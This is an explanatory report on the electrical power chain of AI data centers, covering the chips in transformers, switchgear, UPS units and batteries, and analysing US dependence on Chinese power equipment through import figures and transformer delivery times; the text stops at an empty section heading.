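# Chinese chips and equipment in the power chain of AI data centers

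## How electricity reaches an AI processor, and which chips control it on the way

The power chain of an AI data center is the sequence of devices that carries electricity from the grid connection to the processors. Electricity enters the chain at up to several hundred thousand volts and leaves it at about one volt. The chain includes transformers, breakers, batteries and several kinds of electronic converter. It also includes the pumps, fans and chillers that remove heat, because nearly all the electricity that reaches a processor turns into heat.

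Most of these devices contain small, inexpensive chips that switch the current, measure it or run a control program. These chips have little in common with the advanced processors that train AI models. China accounted for about 31% of their world production at the end of 2023, up from 17% in 2015, according to the Rhodium Group study *Thin Ice* (Goujon, Kleinhans and Gormley, 2024). Chinese factories also supply batteries and finished power equipment. As a result, people in the United States worry both that the supply could stop and that someone could use the equipment to do harm. How serious each risk is depends on the device.

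### From the grid to the rack

Engineers lower the voltage in many steps to limit the heat lost in the wires. They keep it high for as long as insulation and safety allow, and make the last reductions close to the equipment that needs them. Power is voltage times current, and the heat lost in a wire grows with the square of the current, so delivering the same power at half the voltage doubles the current and quadruples the loss in the same wire. A load of 100 megawatts (MW) draws about 170 amperes in each conductor of a three-phase line at 345,000 volts. At 480 volts it would draw about 120,000 amperes, and at one volt 100 million.

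*Scalable Reference Electrical Architectures for Modern Data Centers* (Challa, Zhou and Jhala, 2026) gives a worked example for a site with 100 MW of computing equipment. The design, from Argonne National Laboratory, is not specific to any manufacturer and serves well as a typical case.

Sites much larger than this connect to the high-voltage transmission grid, though *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) notes that utilities have no standard voltage for them. A 400 MW campus needs its own substation with several feeds at 230 or 345 kilovolts (kV), according to Power Magazine. Conductors at these voltages need meters of open air around them and cannot run through a building, so substation transformers lower the voltage, commonly to between 12.47 and 34.5 kV, which insulated cables can carry around the site. In the Argonne design, three sets of transformers carry the full load and a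 fourth is on standby.

Next, switchgear splits the supply into separate feeders. Its breakers disconnect a faulty feeder, so a short circuit in one part of the building does not cut power to the rest. The Argonne design has 40 identical blocks of 2.5 MW. Each block has its own transformer, standby generator, transfer switch and switchboard, as well as four uninterruptible power supply (UPS) modules, four battery cabinets and twelve power distribution units. In total, the site needs 160 UPS modules, 160 battery cabinets and 480 distribution units.

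The transformer in each block lowers the voltage again, to 480 volts in the United States or 400 volts in Europe and Asia, according to *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (Lee, Wojda and colleagues, 2026), a review from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Ordinary industrial breakers, motors and server equipment work at this voltage. The transformer also electrically isolates the building's wiring from the grid.

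The UPS is the first place where the current passes through chips; until then it has passed only through copper windings and metal contacts. A double-conversion UPS turns the incoming alternating current (AC) into direct current (DC) and then back into AC. Batteries, which store only DC, can supply power between the two conversions the moment the grid fails, and they need to last only until the standby generator takes over. Because the UPS generates its own AC output, brief dips in the grid supply do not reach the servers. Some AI sites may do without a UPS. In *Large Loads*, a report for grid engineers, Meier, Wright and colleagues (2026) consider one unnecessary where a training run regularly saves its progress and can resume after an outage.

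Distribution units and overhead busbars then carry the 480-volt supply to the racks. They contain breakers and meters, and in this layout they divide the power among rows of racks without converting it.

### From the rack to the processor

Processors need DC, so the server power supply makes the final conversion from AC. Wiring in the rack first divides the three-phase supply into single phases, which brings 480 volts down to 277, or 415 volts down to 240. *How AI Load Swings Reduce Datacenter Power Conversion Efficiency* (2026) describes the stages inside a power supply with a 240-volt input. The first stage produces about 400 volts DC and keeps the unit's current in step with the voltage wave, so the upstream wiring does not carry extra current that delivers no power. The second stage uses a small transformer to lower the voltage to about 48 to 51 volts.

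Roughly 48 volts is a compromise, because a lower voltage would need even thicker copper in the rack and a much higher one would be dangerous to touch. Technicians have to be able to slide a server tray in or out while the rack is running. The chip designer Nvidia uses 54 volts. Its current power shelf, a drawer of several power supplies side by side, delivers 110 kilowatts, so 100 MW of such racks would need more than 900 shelves. Nvidia's white paper *800 VDC Architecture* (Huntington and Tu) describes 480 volts AC to the rack and 54 volts DC inside it as still the default, with 800-volt DC as an additional option.

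The last two conversions take place on the server tray. One converter lowers the voltage to about 12 volts, and voltage regulators beside the processor then lower it to the final level, which *EasyRider* (2026) puts at 0.8 to 1.2 volts. The transistors in an advanced processor are so small that a much higher voltage would destroy them. The regulators have to be close to the processor because the current is now very high. A processor that draws 1,000 amperes through a path with a resistance of only one ten-thousandth of an ohm loses a tenth of a volt on the way, about a tenth of its supply voltage, and 100 watts as heat. According to Lee and colleagues, the regulators cover most of the area of a card that holds a GPU, the type of processor that does most AI work.

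The intermediate step at 12 volts makes regulation easier. A basic regulator switches its input on and off rapidly and smooths the resulting pulses, so the output voltage equals the input voltage times the fraction of time the switch is on. To produce 0.8 volts from 12, the switch must be on for about 7% of each cycle. From 48 volts, the switch would be on for less than 2% of each cycle, which leaves little room for precise control when the processor's demand jumps.

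Power for cooling branches off earlier in the chain. In the data center model of *Dynamic Modeling of Transmission Networks, Grid-Following Inverters, and UPS-Based AI Data Centers* (2026), the cooling motors connect to the 480-volt supply alongside the UPS and have no battery behind them, so grid disturbances affect them but not the servers. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes how coolant distribution units circulate liquid through the racks, chillers cool it, and towers release the heat outdoors. The cooling system can consume 10 to 20% of the site's power. Its controllers matter because cooling reacts far more slowly than the computing load changes, and processors that run too hot have to slow down.

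### The chips along the way

Nearly all the control chips in this equipment are mature-node chips, also called legacy chips. A node is a generation of manufacturing process, named by a length in nanometers, and newer nodes have smaller numbers. In its 2023 rules for chip subsidies, the US Commerce Department defined legacy chips as those made at 28 nanometers or larger. The best processors are made at nodes below 5 nanometers.

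A UPS contains all the main kinds of chip. Its power switches are transistors that carry large currents and turn on and off thousands of times a second. They waste little energy when fully on or fully off, and the UPS times their pulses to convert DC into an AC wave or AC into DC. According to Song and colleagues, insulated-gate bipolar transistors suit the higher voltages and moderate speeds of a UPS, while server power supplies and voltage regulators need faster switches, some made of gallium nitride or silicon carbide instead of silicon.

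Sensor chips measure current, voltage and temperature and turn the readings into numbers. A microcontroller, a small computer on one chip, runs the device's firmware, the stored control program that compares those numbers with their targets and calculates when each switch should open or close. The microcontroller's output is too weak to operate a large transistor, so a gate driver turns it into a strong, well-timed pulse. Communication chips connect the device to neighboring devices, to the building's control room and sometimes, over the internet, to its manufacturer.

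| Equipment | Voltage it delivers | Where the chips are |
|---|---|---|
| Substation transformer | 12.47–34.5 kV AC | Sensors and microcontrollers in its monitoring equipment |
| Switchgear | 12.47–34.5 kV AC | Microcontrollers, sensors and communication chips in the relays that trip the breakers |
| Transformer in each block | 480 V AC | Sensors, where it has a monitor |
| UPS | 480 V AC | All five kinds |
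| Battery cabinet | Several hundred volts DC | Sensors, microcontrollers and communication chips in the battery management system |
| Distribution unit | 480 V AC | Sensors and communication chips in the meters |
| Server power supply | 48–54 V DC | Fast power switches, gate drivers, sensors, microcontrollers |
| Voltage regulator | About 1 V DC | Power switches, often in one package with their drivers, and a control chip |
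| Cooling equipment | None (it uses 480 V AC) | Power switches in the motor drives; sensors, microcontrollers and communication chips in the controllers |

Older processes suit these jobs better than new ones. Shrinking a transistor thins its insulation, and a chip that has to withstand 20 volts, or 600, needs thick insulation and generous spacing. Goujon and colleagues associate nodes of 130 nanometers and above mainly with power chips, 80 to 110 with analog and mixed-signal chips such as sensors, and roughly 20 to 65 with microcontrollers. The industry also counts single power switches as mature-node chips, although their material and voltage rating matter more than the nanometer figure. Older production equipment is also cheaper to run, and a microcontroller that reads a thermometer and starts a fan gains nothing from billions of transistors. People in the industry call the 28-nanometer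 process the "forever node" because it is so economical for such work.

Makers of electrical equipment also want to buy the same chip for as long as the equipment is in service, which may be ten years or more. Switching to a different chip can require a new circuit board, new firmware and another round of safety tests.

### What makes a device Chinese

People call a piece of equipment Chinese for different reasons. They may mean that it carries a Chinese brand, that a Chinese company owns the brand, or that final assembly took place in China. They may mean that its large subsystems came from China, or that a factory there fabricated one of its chips (made the circuit on a silicon wafer) or packaged one (put the finished piece into its protective case). Or they may mean that a Chinese company controls the firmware and can access the device remotely for service.

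A hypothetical battery cabinet could count as Chinese by some measures and not by others. It bears the name of an American company with American owners, and workers in Mexico assembled it. Its lithium cells came from a factory in China. A European firm designed the microcontroller in its battery management system, a foundry in Shanghai fabricated it, and a plant in Malaysia packaged it. The American company wrote the firmware and handles updates itself. The cabinet is Chinese if judged by its cells or by where the microcontroller was fabricated, but not if judged by brand, ownership or assembly. If the cell supplier had also written the firmware and kept a remote login for maintenance, a Chinese company could change how the cabinet behaves, even though every physical part would be the same.

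"Fabricated in China" can mean made in a Chinese-owned contract factory, or foundry, or in a Chinese plant that belongs to a foreign company such as Texas Instruments, Samsung or TSMC. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors* separates the two, based on a survey that began in January 2024 and drew answers from 97 companies that put chips into their products. Measured by sales, 66% of those products contained or probably contained at least one chip from a Chinese-owned foundry, and the figure rose to 84% when foreign-owned plants in China were included. But the Chinese-owned foundries had made only about 2.8% of all the chips in the products, and American or European companies had designed virtually all of those. The presence of one such chip is therefore weak evidence of how far a product depends on China. The survey covered industries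 from cars to medical devices, so its figures don't measure data center equipment in particular.

Tracing a chip to its factory is hard because the company that designed it often did not make it, and frequently nothing visible on the chip shows who did. Equipment makers also buy many chips through distributors or on finished circuit boards, whose suppliers may treat the details as confidential. Forty-four percent of the companies in the survey could not determine whether their products contained chips from Chinese-owned foundries.

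### Disruption and tampering

Supply disruption is the loss or delay of new equipment, parts or service for any reason, such as a Chinese export ban, a US import ban or a factory fire. Tampering is a deliberate change to hardware, firmware or remote access that lets someone harm or spy on the user. Goujon and colleagues treat the two as separate reasons to regulate Chinese chips, the first concerning economic leverage and the second cybersecurity.

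They also differ in timing. *Electrotech Moneyball*, a Carnegie Mellon University paper by Benich, Stewart and Krejsa, argues that for much electrical hardware a cutoff would be a slow industrial problem, because equipment already in place would keep working. It argues that the more urgent danger is the remote connections that manufacturers build into modern equipment for diagnostics and updates, which could also be used to change a device's settings or disable it. The paper therefore distinguishes "dumb" parts such as battery cells from "smart" ones such as battery management systems. Idaho National Laboratory (2025) ranked the parts of a battery storage system by how critical their function is, and similarly placed communications, battery management and inverters (which turn the battery's DC into AC) ahead of the cells.

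The Chinese cells in the American-branded cabinet are mainly a supply risk. If shipments stopped, the owner could keep running the cabinet but might struggle to buy another or replace a worn-out pack. The firmware and remote login are more of a tampering risk, because the maker could use its login to shut the cabinet down. They can also create a supply problem if the maker stops answering service calls.

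## What import figures say about US dependence on Chinese power equipment

China supplies roughly half to two-thirds of the lithium-ion batteries that the United States imports, depending on the measure. Its direct share of transformer imports is only about 3% by value, and its share of high-voltage breaker imports is under 1%. Yet some published figures for China's transformer share run as high as 54%. The figures differ mostly because analysts included different products, covered different months, and measured imports in different units (pieces, dollars or tons).

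Nearly all the figures come from US customs records. Importers declare each shipment's country of origin, value, quantity and product code. The first four digits of the code give a broad heading, and further digits narrow it down. Heading 8504, for example, covers transformers, inductors and static converters (electronic devices that turn AC into DC or DC into AC). It includes both phone chargers and substation transformers that weigh hundreds of tons.

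### How one year's trade gives several percentages

Suppose a country imports ten small transformers worth 1 each and two large ones worth 40 each, and China supplies eight of the small ones and neither of the large ones. China's share of imports is then 67% by units (8 of 12) but 9% by value (8 of 90). Counting only small transformers gives 80%, and counting only large ones gives zero. All four percentages are correct, but the 67% is of no use to a utility that needs a large transformer.

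China's share of import value can also fall while its shipments grow. Suppose that in the next year China sells sixteen small transformers instead of eight, other countries again sell two small ones, and purchases of large ones rise from two to ten. Chinese shipments double, but China's share of the value falls from 9% to about 4%. Something similar seems to have happened in the real market.

### Batteries

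A widely repeated figure puts China's share of US battery imports above 40%. It comes from a Bloomberg (2026) feature on the electrical parts that AI data centers need, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled*, which gives no product code or period for the figure. CNBC published the same number in September 2026. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, which relayed the CNBC story, attributes it to Yury Dvorkin of Johns Hopkins University, along with a 30% share for transformers and switchgear that also matches Bloomberg's. The Bloomberg and CNBC reports probably share an origin, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

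Other estimates are higher, and some of their publishers have a stake in the subject. Rystad Energy, which published *US executive order targets Chinese grid hardware* (2026), and S&P Global, which published *US lithium-ion battery imports rebound in Q2 despite trade friction* (2026), sell market data to energy companies. *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot* uses its figures to argue for subsidies and trade measures, and its publisher, the Coalition for Prosperous America, represents US producers. *Power Surge*, a chapter of the 2025 annual report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), treats import shares as a measure of Chinese leverage. Congress set up the USCC to look for security risks in trade with China. *South Korean Firms Are Powering U.S. Energy Storage*, by Park and Je, presents Korean battery makers as an alternative to Chinese ones, and the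 Korea Economic Institute distributes it on behalf of a Korean government institute.

| Published by | Chinese share of imports | Products | Period | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, via Tom's Hardware | Over 40% | Batteries, code unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Rystad Energy | 50% | Lithium-ion, code unspecified | July 2025–June 2026 | Value |
| Coalition for a Prosperous America | 59% | All lithium-ion (8507.60) | 2025 | Value |
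| USCC | 61% | Lithium-ion except for electric vehicles (8507.60.0020) | 2024 | Unspecified |
| Park and Je | 63.5% | Lithium-ion except for electric vehicles | 2025 | Unspecified |
| S&P Global | 66.5% | All lithium-ion | April–June 2026 | Weight |

Timing explains part of the spread. By the Coalition's count, China's share rose from 44% in 2020 to 71% in 2023, then fell to 69% in 2024 and 59% in 2025. Rystad's period ends six months later than the Coalition's, so its 50% may be a later point on the same decline. Buyers had rushed to import batteries before new US tariffs and tax rules took effect. Imports peaked at 385,829 metric tons in the last quarter of 2024, according to S&P Global, and were about 171,000 tons in the first quarter of 2026. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *US battery imports fall to five-year low* reports that the higher tariffs have pushed Chinese battery imports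 to their lowest level since 2021. Energy-Storage.news' *EV slowdown creates potential lifeline for US energy storage amid FEOC, tariffs* still gave a figure of about 75% around the start of 2026, but that fits the period before the drop better than the period after it.

China's share by weight fell from 77% in the second quarter of 2025 to 60.3% in the first quarter of 2026, but rose to 66.5% the next quarter.

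China's share also depends on whether batteries are measured by weight or by value, because a ton of Chinese batteries costs less than a ton from elsewhere. S&P Global's quarterly figures imply a Chinese share of about 64% by weight for the first half of 2026. If the share by value was close to Rystad's 50%, a ton of Chinese batteries was worth a little over half as much as a ton of other batteries. One reason is that China specializes in lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cells, which the Coalition describes as about 35% cheaper to make than the main nickel-based type. LFP cells also store less energy per kilogram. China's share of storage capacity therefore probably lies between its share by value, which understates it, and its share by weight, which overstates it.

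Leaving out electric vehicle batteries should raise China's share, because Chinese companies are strongest in stationary storage. The 2025 figures fit this pattern, at 63.5% for non-vehicle batteries and 59% overall. The 2024 figures do not, because the USCC's 61% for non-vehicle batteries is lower than the Coalition's 69% for all lithium-ion batteries. If both were shares of value, vehicle batteries would have to make up at least a fifth of all imports and China would have to supply essentially all of them. More likely, the USCC counted individual batteries, which would give a phone battery the same weight as a battery container.

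Bloomberg's "over 40%" is harder to interpret. It is compatible with any of the higher figures, since 59% is also over 40%. If the category included lead-acid as well as lithium-ion batteries, that could have lowered the share.

These percentages leave out American production, so they don't give the Chinese share of batteries in use. According to the Coalition, about two-thirds of the battery cells installed in the United States in 2025 were imported. If China made 59% of those, it made roughly 40% of all cells installed that year. According to Canary Media, about three-fifths of the lithium-ion batteries in current grid installations are Chinese. In Latitude Media's *Three questions left open by Trump's bulk power executive order*, Ben Boucher, a supply chain analyst at the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, said that removing all Chinese batteries would affect 95% of US storage systems. He was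 speaking off the cuff, and about equipment already in place, some of it bought when China's share was higher.

### Transformers

| Published by | Chinese share of imports | Products | Period | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rystad Energy | 3% | Transformers, code unspecified | July 2025–June 2026 | Value |
| Coalition for a Prosperous America | 10% | All of heading 8504 | 2025 | Value |
| USCC | 10% | "High-voltage transformers", probably 8504.34 | 2024 | Unspecified |
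| Bloomberg, via Tom's Hardware | Near 30% | Certain types of transformer and switchgear | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| USCC | 54% | "Low-voltage transformers", probably power supplies | 2024 | Unspecified |

The Coalition's 10%, down from 27% in 2020, is China's share of all US imports under heading 8504, which includes chargers and power supplies. Climate Leadership Council's *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026) uses only the seven codes that cover transformers, 8504.21 to 8504.34. Mexico supplied 34% of this narrower group in the year to July 2026, but only 18% of the whole heading in 2025 ($6.3 billion of $35.4 billion), because it sells the United States many transformers and comparatively few small power supplies. The reverse is probably true of China, so a 10% share of the whole heading could easily be compatible with Rystad's 3% for transformers alone.

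The USCC's 54% figure is probably mislabeled. Its notes list seven codes for transformers, inverters and rectifiers together, but only one, 8504.34, is for transformers. The other six are for static converters. The tariff text in Wove's *With a power output not exceeding 50 W* describes one of these as power supplies of up to 50 watts, and Base's *Schedule B 8504.40.95.40* describes another as power supplies above 500 watts. None of the seven codes covers small transformers, yet the USCC places low-voltage transformers in its highest category of dependence, alongside batteries.

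The Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers* also casts doubt on the 54% figure. It names Taiwan, Canada and Mexico as the chief foreign suppliers of distribution transformers, which lower the voltage for homes and businesses. The USCC's 10% figure for high-voltage transformers leaves out almost all large substation transformers. It is based on code 8504.34, which covers units above 500 kilovolt-amperes that are not filled with liquid, while large substation transformers are almost always filled with oil and come under other codes.

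Using Wood Mackenzie data, Bloomberg reported that the number of high-power transformers imported from China rose more than fivefold, from fewer than 1,500 in 2022 to more than 8,000 in the first ten months of 2025. ServerNews' *Развитие ИИ в США теперь зависит от электрооборудования из Китая*, a Russian summary of the article, notes that China's share of transformer and switchgear imports had nevertheless been falling. Imports from other countries grew faster.

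A rough calculation shows that most of these 8,000 transformers must be medium-sized, more like the ones that feed one block of a data center than the ones in its substation. China's sales to the United States under the whole of heading 8504 came to $3.6 billion in 2025. Even if these transformers had accounted for all of that, their average price would have been less than $450,000, while a large substation transformer costs several million dollars.

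Some Chinese transformers are very large, though, and data centers appear to be buying them. In Wood Mackenzie's *US executive order banning Chinese bulk-power equipment*, Boucher says that utilities have largely avoided Chinese suppliers since an earlier federal ban in 2020, but data center developers have bought Chinese transformers of 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA) and above to shorten their wait. One such transformer can carry about 100 MW. Boucher also told Latitude Media that US imports of large Chinese transformers had quadrupled since 2023, in step with demand from data centers. Rystad's 3% is an average over all transformers and all buyers, so China's share of the large units that data centers buy could be several times higher.

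The United States depends heavily on imported transformers. According to RMI's *Solving the Gridlock*, domestic factories met only 20% of demand for large power transformers in 2025 and about half of demand for distribution transformers. The Congressional Research Service gives a lower import share for distribution transformers, 25 to 30%. If Rystad's 3% also applied to large transformers, China would directly supply 2 to 3% of the US market for them by value.

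### Switchgear and inverters

The Coalition reports that China's share of US switchgear imports fell from 14% in 2020 to 6% in 2025, while total imports grew from $12.3 billion to $21.7 billion. Mexico supplied 40%. These figures cover heading 8537, which consists of assembled panels and cabinets. High-voltage breakers come under a separate heading, 8535. Rystad finds that China supplies less than 1% of those imports, while South Korea, Mexico and Canada together supply 74%. Bloomberg's figure of nearly 30% can only describe a few narrower product types, not switchgear as a whole.

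Estimates of US dependence on Chinese inverters vary with whether they count inverters by where they were shipped from or by who made them. According to the USCC, China's share of US inverter imports dropped from 49% in 2020 to 19% in 2023, then rose to 29% in 2024. Rystad reports that the value of China's inverter exports to the United States fell by 34% between 2022 and 2025, and attributes the fall to a US tax credit that drew assembly onshore. Both figures are based on where the inverters were shipped from. Utility Dive counts by manufacturer and reports that Chinese companies supplied about 40% of US inverter volumes in 2025. That share includes inverters that Chinese companies built in other countries, which customs records list as imports from those countries. The share by country matters more for assessing the risk of supply disruption, while the manufacturer's nationality matters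 more for the risk of tampering.

According to the Coalition's data, US imports of lithium-ion batteries, switchgear and everything under heading 8504 grew from $33.2 billion in 2020 to $77.1 billion in 2025. About $17 billion of the 2025 total came directly from China, including some $12 billion of batteries. Wood Mackenzie estimates that since the start of 2025 the US has imported more than $22 billion of the equipment covered by the August 2026 executive order on grid equipment, almost all of it from China. Its product list and period differ from the Coalition's, but the order of magnitude is similar.

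### What customs records leave out

Customs records may not show that goods are Chinese if they arrive through another country. The Coalition found that China's exports to Vietnam under heading 8504 rose by $1.5 billion between 2020 and 2025, while US imports from Vietnam under the same heading rose by about the same amount. It considers this a sign that exporters may be relabeling Chinese transformers to avoid tariffs, and asks the government to investigate.

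The match suggests rerouting but is weak evidence for it. Vietnam's many electronics factories could be building Chinese power supplies and inductors into other products, and Vietnam's own exports could have grown for unrelated reasons. The numbers match less well for Thailand. Chinese exports to Thailand rose by $1.1 billion, while Thai exports to the United States rose by $2.5 billion. The Coalition itself rules out much rerouting of switchgear through Mexico, which shipped $41.5 billion of it to the United States over the period and bought only $0.46 billion from China.

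Import figures also miss Chinese parts inside other countries' products, which is a larger gap. Under US customs rules, a product's origin is generally the last country where a manufacturer substantially transformed it. A switchboard built in Mexico around a Chinese controller therefore counts as Mexican. The Chinese-made chips in the Bureau of Industry and Security's survey would also be missing from these import shares unless they were imported separately.

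*What the US executive order on bulk-power systems gets right* (Derentz, Willey and Bazilian, 2026) ranks China only third among suppliers of complete battery storage systems in the first half of 2026, behind South Korea and Japan, but first for lithium-ion batteries as a whole. It also points out that systems from allied countries often contain Chinese components.

The Climate Leadership Council, a policy group that works on carbon tariffs, separates direct exposure to China from indirect exposure through the materials and parts that transformer makers elsewhere buy from China. Rystad warns that a US ban could also reach some of these makers' products if the government counts Korean or Mexican plants with Chinese owners or components as Chinese.

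The USCC uses testimony to estimate how common hidden Chinese parts are. It reports that more than 90% of power electronics, battery technology, control components and sensors contain at least one critical component from China, and that at least 70% are made entirely there. These percentages cover a very wide range of products and do not come from customs data. They are hard to reconcile with the much lower shares for finished inverters and switchgear, and they are a poor guide to any single device.

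According to China Daily's *Chinese firms unfazed by US grid equipment curbs* (2026), leading Chinese makers of power equipment expected little effect from the August order because they earn little revenue directly from the United States. China Daily is a state newspaper, and the companies have reasons to reassure investors. Still, their account agrees with Rystad's low figures for transformers and breakers, though both cover only direct sales.

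Customs records do not show which imports end up in data centers. The Coalition's report describes its totals as data center equipment, but they include everything imported under the customs codes it chose. The lithium-ion total includes batteries for cars, laptops and power tools, and the transformer total includes units for factories, solar farms and utilities. The Coalition also says US utilities bought the 8,000 Chinese transformers, but Boucher, whose firm supplied the count, says that utilities mostly avoid Chinese suppliers and that data centers are the buyers.

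Data center companies could settle the question by disclosing where they get their electrical equipment, but few do. Most of those Bloomberg asked declined to comment, including Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Amazon and Microsoft said only that they plan their purchases ahead of time.

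## Transformers, switchgear and power distribution

A substation transformer is almost entirely steel, copper and oil. The chips that control and protect it sit in separate boxes, which technicians can replace without replacing the transformer. Switchgear and busways are much the same. Data center developers buy this equipment from China mainly to save time, because most suppliers take two years or more to deliver a large transformer and Chinese factories take less than one.

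### How a transformer works

A transformer has two coils of wire around a shared steel core. Alternating current in the first coil magnetizes the core in one direction and then the other, 60 times a second, and the changing magnetism produces a voltage in the second coil. Each coil's voltage is proportional to its number of turns, so a transformer that lowers 345 kV to 34.5 kV has ten turns on its high-voltage coil for every turn on the other. Manufacturers build the core from thin sheets of electrical steel, a silicon alloy that loses little energy as its magnetism reverses. Paper and oil insulate the coils, and the oil also carries heat to radiators outside the tank.

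A US-made transformer for a Texas data center weighs about 168 metric tons and is more than nine meters long, according to Transformer Technology's *PTT delivers transformer for Texas data center project*. *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, 2026) gives average material contents that work out to 103 tons of steel and 7 tons of copper for a conventional 100 MVA transformer. The smaller transformers inside data centers use about four times as much copper per unit of capacity.

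A transformer can work without a chip, but the controls for its tap changer need one. The tap changer is a motor-driven switch that compensates for changes in grid voltage as demand varies during the day, by adding a few turns to one coil or removing them. An electronic control in a nearby cabinet measures the output voltage and starts the motor. If the control fails, the transformer keeps running at its last setting, and an operator can usually move the switch by hand.

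If the transformer itself fails, the equipment behind it loses grid power until a spare takes over. The site in the Argonne design has a standby set of transformers, so it can lose one set and still carry its full load. Losing a second would leave grid power for only two-thirds of the load. Standby generators could supply the rest for a while, but replacing the transformers could take years.

### Switchgear, busways and rack units

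Medium-voltage switchgear is a row of metal cabinets that contain circuit breakers. Small sensor coils measure the current in each feeder, and a specialized computer called a protective relay checks the readings many times per AC cycle. When the relay detects a short circuit, it releases a spring that pulls the breaker's contacts apart, typically inside a sealed vacuum chamber. The arc between the contacts goes out when the alternating current next passes through zero, usually within a hundredth of a second.

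A breaker that opens by mistake cuts off one feeder, and the blocks on that feeder switch to their batteries and generators. If a breaker fails to open during a short circuit, another one further upstream has to disconnect a larger part of the site, and a fault that lasts too long can destroy a transformer.

Inside the building, a busway carries power along a row of racks through copper or aluminum bars in a long metal housing. Technicians plug in tap-off boxes with their own breakers wherever a rack needs power. A rack power distribution unit works like an industrial power strip, and many models can measure the current at each outlet and switch outlets on and off over the network. Losing a busway can affect a whole row, while losing a rack unit affects one rack. Many data centers give each server two separate feeds, so the servers keep running when one feed fails if the other can carry the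 full load.

### Which parts hold chips

| Part with chips | Can technicians replace it separately? | What happens if it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Protective relay | Yes, with new wiring and settings | Breakers may not open during a fault, unless a backup relay takes over |
| Tap-changer control | Yes | The transformer no longer adjusts its voltage automatically |
| Transformer monitor | Yes | Operators lose early warning of overheating or failing insulation |
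| Trip unit (the relay built into a low-voltage breaker) | Often in large breakers, rarely in small ones | The breaker may not open during a fault |
| Meter | Yes | Operators lose readings, but power continues |
| Network card of a rack unit | Often; otherwise they replace the whole strip | Operators lose remote readings and switching, but outlets normally stay on |

A replacement relay needs its own settings and tests, and the feeder may have to be off during the work. Trip units usually fit only breakers from the same manufacturer, so an owner who distrusts the trip unit may have to replace the breaker too. Once the parts arrive, though, the work should take days or weeks. A developer can also order a Chinese transformer with a relay and tap-changer control from another country.

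Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing the Modern Grid* (2026) warns that digital grid equipment often has unencrypted communications and permanent remote access. In a conventional transformer, the parts with these weaknesses are the easiest to replace.

### How long buyers wait

Sources disagree about how long buyers waited before the shortage. The research firm Sightline Climate puts delivery times at 24 to 30 months before 2020 and up to five years now, according to Zhou's summary of Bloomberg's reporting in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), by NIAC, a council that advises the US president on infrastructure, gives about 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024. A Wood Mackenzie survey found an average of 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect power plants to the grid, according to Global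 Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026).

Sightline's earlier figure, equal to 104 to 130 weeks, probably describes the largest custom-built transformers. If it were an average for all large transformers, waits would hardly have changed, which contradicts the other evidence on the market. "Up to five years" is the top of the current range, though RMI puts the top at four. The average wait has probably risen from about one year to about two and a half.

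High-voltage breakers are also scarce. The wait for one reached about 151 weeks by late 2023, roughly double its pre-pandemic length, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Supply-chain delays, rising equipment prices threaten electricity grid*.

These waits are longer than the time it takes to build a data center, which Bloomberg puts at under 18 months and Global Data Center Hub at roughly two years. Some developers therefore order power equipment before a project has a customer or final approval. Others pay for faster delivery, since electrical equipment makes up less than 10% of a data center's cost, according to ServerNews. Hitachi Energy, a Japanese-owned manufacturer, flew two transformers of more than 80 tons each from Poland to Chicago for one US data center, Rzeczpospolita reports. The developer Crusoe has refurbished transformers from closed power plants and started to make its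 own switchgear.

### How large the shortage is

Wood Mackenzie estimates the 2026 shortage at about 15% for power transformers and about 8% for substation equipment. In August 2025, it put that year's shortage at 30% for power transformers and 10% for distribution transformers, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese suppliers set to gain from global AI boom despite trade tensions*. It also expected the power transformer shortage to shrink to 5% by 2030, according to EEPower's *Transformer Supply Chain Woes Persist as Energy Demand Grows*. If Wood Mackenzie measured the shortage the same way both times, the power transformer shortage has halved in a year. A steady decline to 5% by 2030 would have left it at 25% in 2026.

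Two segments that matter to data centers differ from the average. Wood Mackenzie considers transformers above 100 MVA, which serve whole campuses, the scarcest. It expects the shortage of three-phase pad-mounted transformers to get worse, partly because of data centers. These transformers sit on a concrete base at ground level and can feed individual blocks of a data center.

Its forecast for hyperscale data centers, the very large sites that cloud companies use, shows how quickly demand could grow. According to tED magazine, the number of pad-mounted transformers rises from 1,573 in 2025 to 9,395 in 2030, and the number of medium-voltage switchgear units from 786 to 4,698. Panel boards and power distribution units also increase almost exactly sixfold, so the numbers seem to come from multiplying a single projection of data center construction by a fixed list of equipment. If construction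 is slower than projected, all of these numbers are too high.

### Why developers turned to Chinese makers

Canada, Mexico and South Korea are still the largest suppliers of high-power transformers for US data centers, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese companies deliver faster, however. Matty Zhao, an analyst at Bank of America Securities, told Nikkei Asia that they take less than a year, while American, European, Japanese and South Korean suppliers take two to three years.

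One reason is the size of the Chinese industry. Pan (2026) writes in *China Logs Record Transformer Exports Driven by AI Computing Boom* that China makes about 60% of the world's transformers. A marketing manager at a small Chinese manufacturer told Nikkei Asia that the industry no longer needs to import electrical steel, and that a weak home market has pushed companies to look for orders abroad. Manufacturers elsewhere cannot catch up quickly because obtaining winding machines and training workers both take years.

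Most transformers that China exports are much smaller than substation transformers. Pan gives an average price of about $28,200 per exported unit in 2025, so the $8.9 billion total represents more than 300,000 transformers. That total is a poor measure of how many large ones China can supply.

Utilities, which mostly avoid Chinese equipment, have benefited less from this speed. According to RMI, they buy from lists of preferred suppliers that new manufacturers find hard to join. A data center developer that builds its own substation can probably choose more freely.

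### Evidence of deliveries

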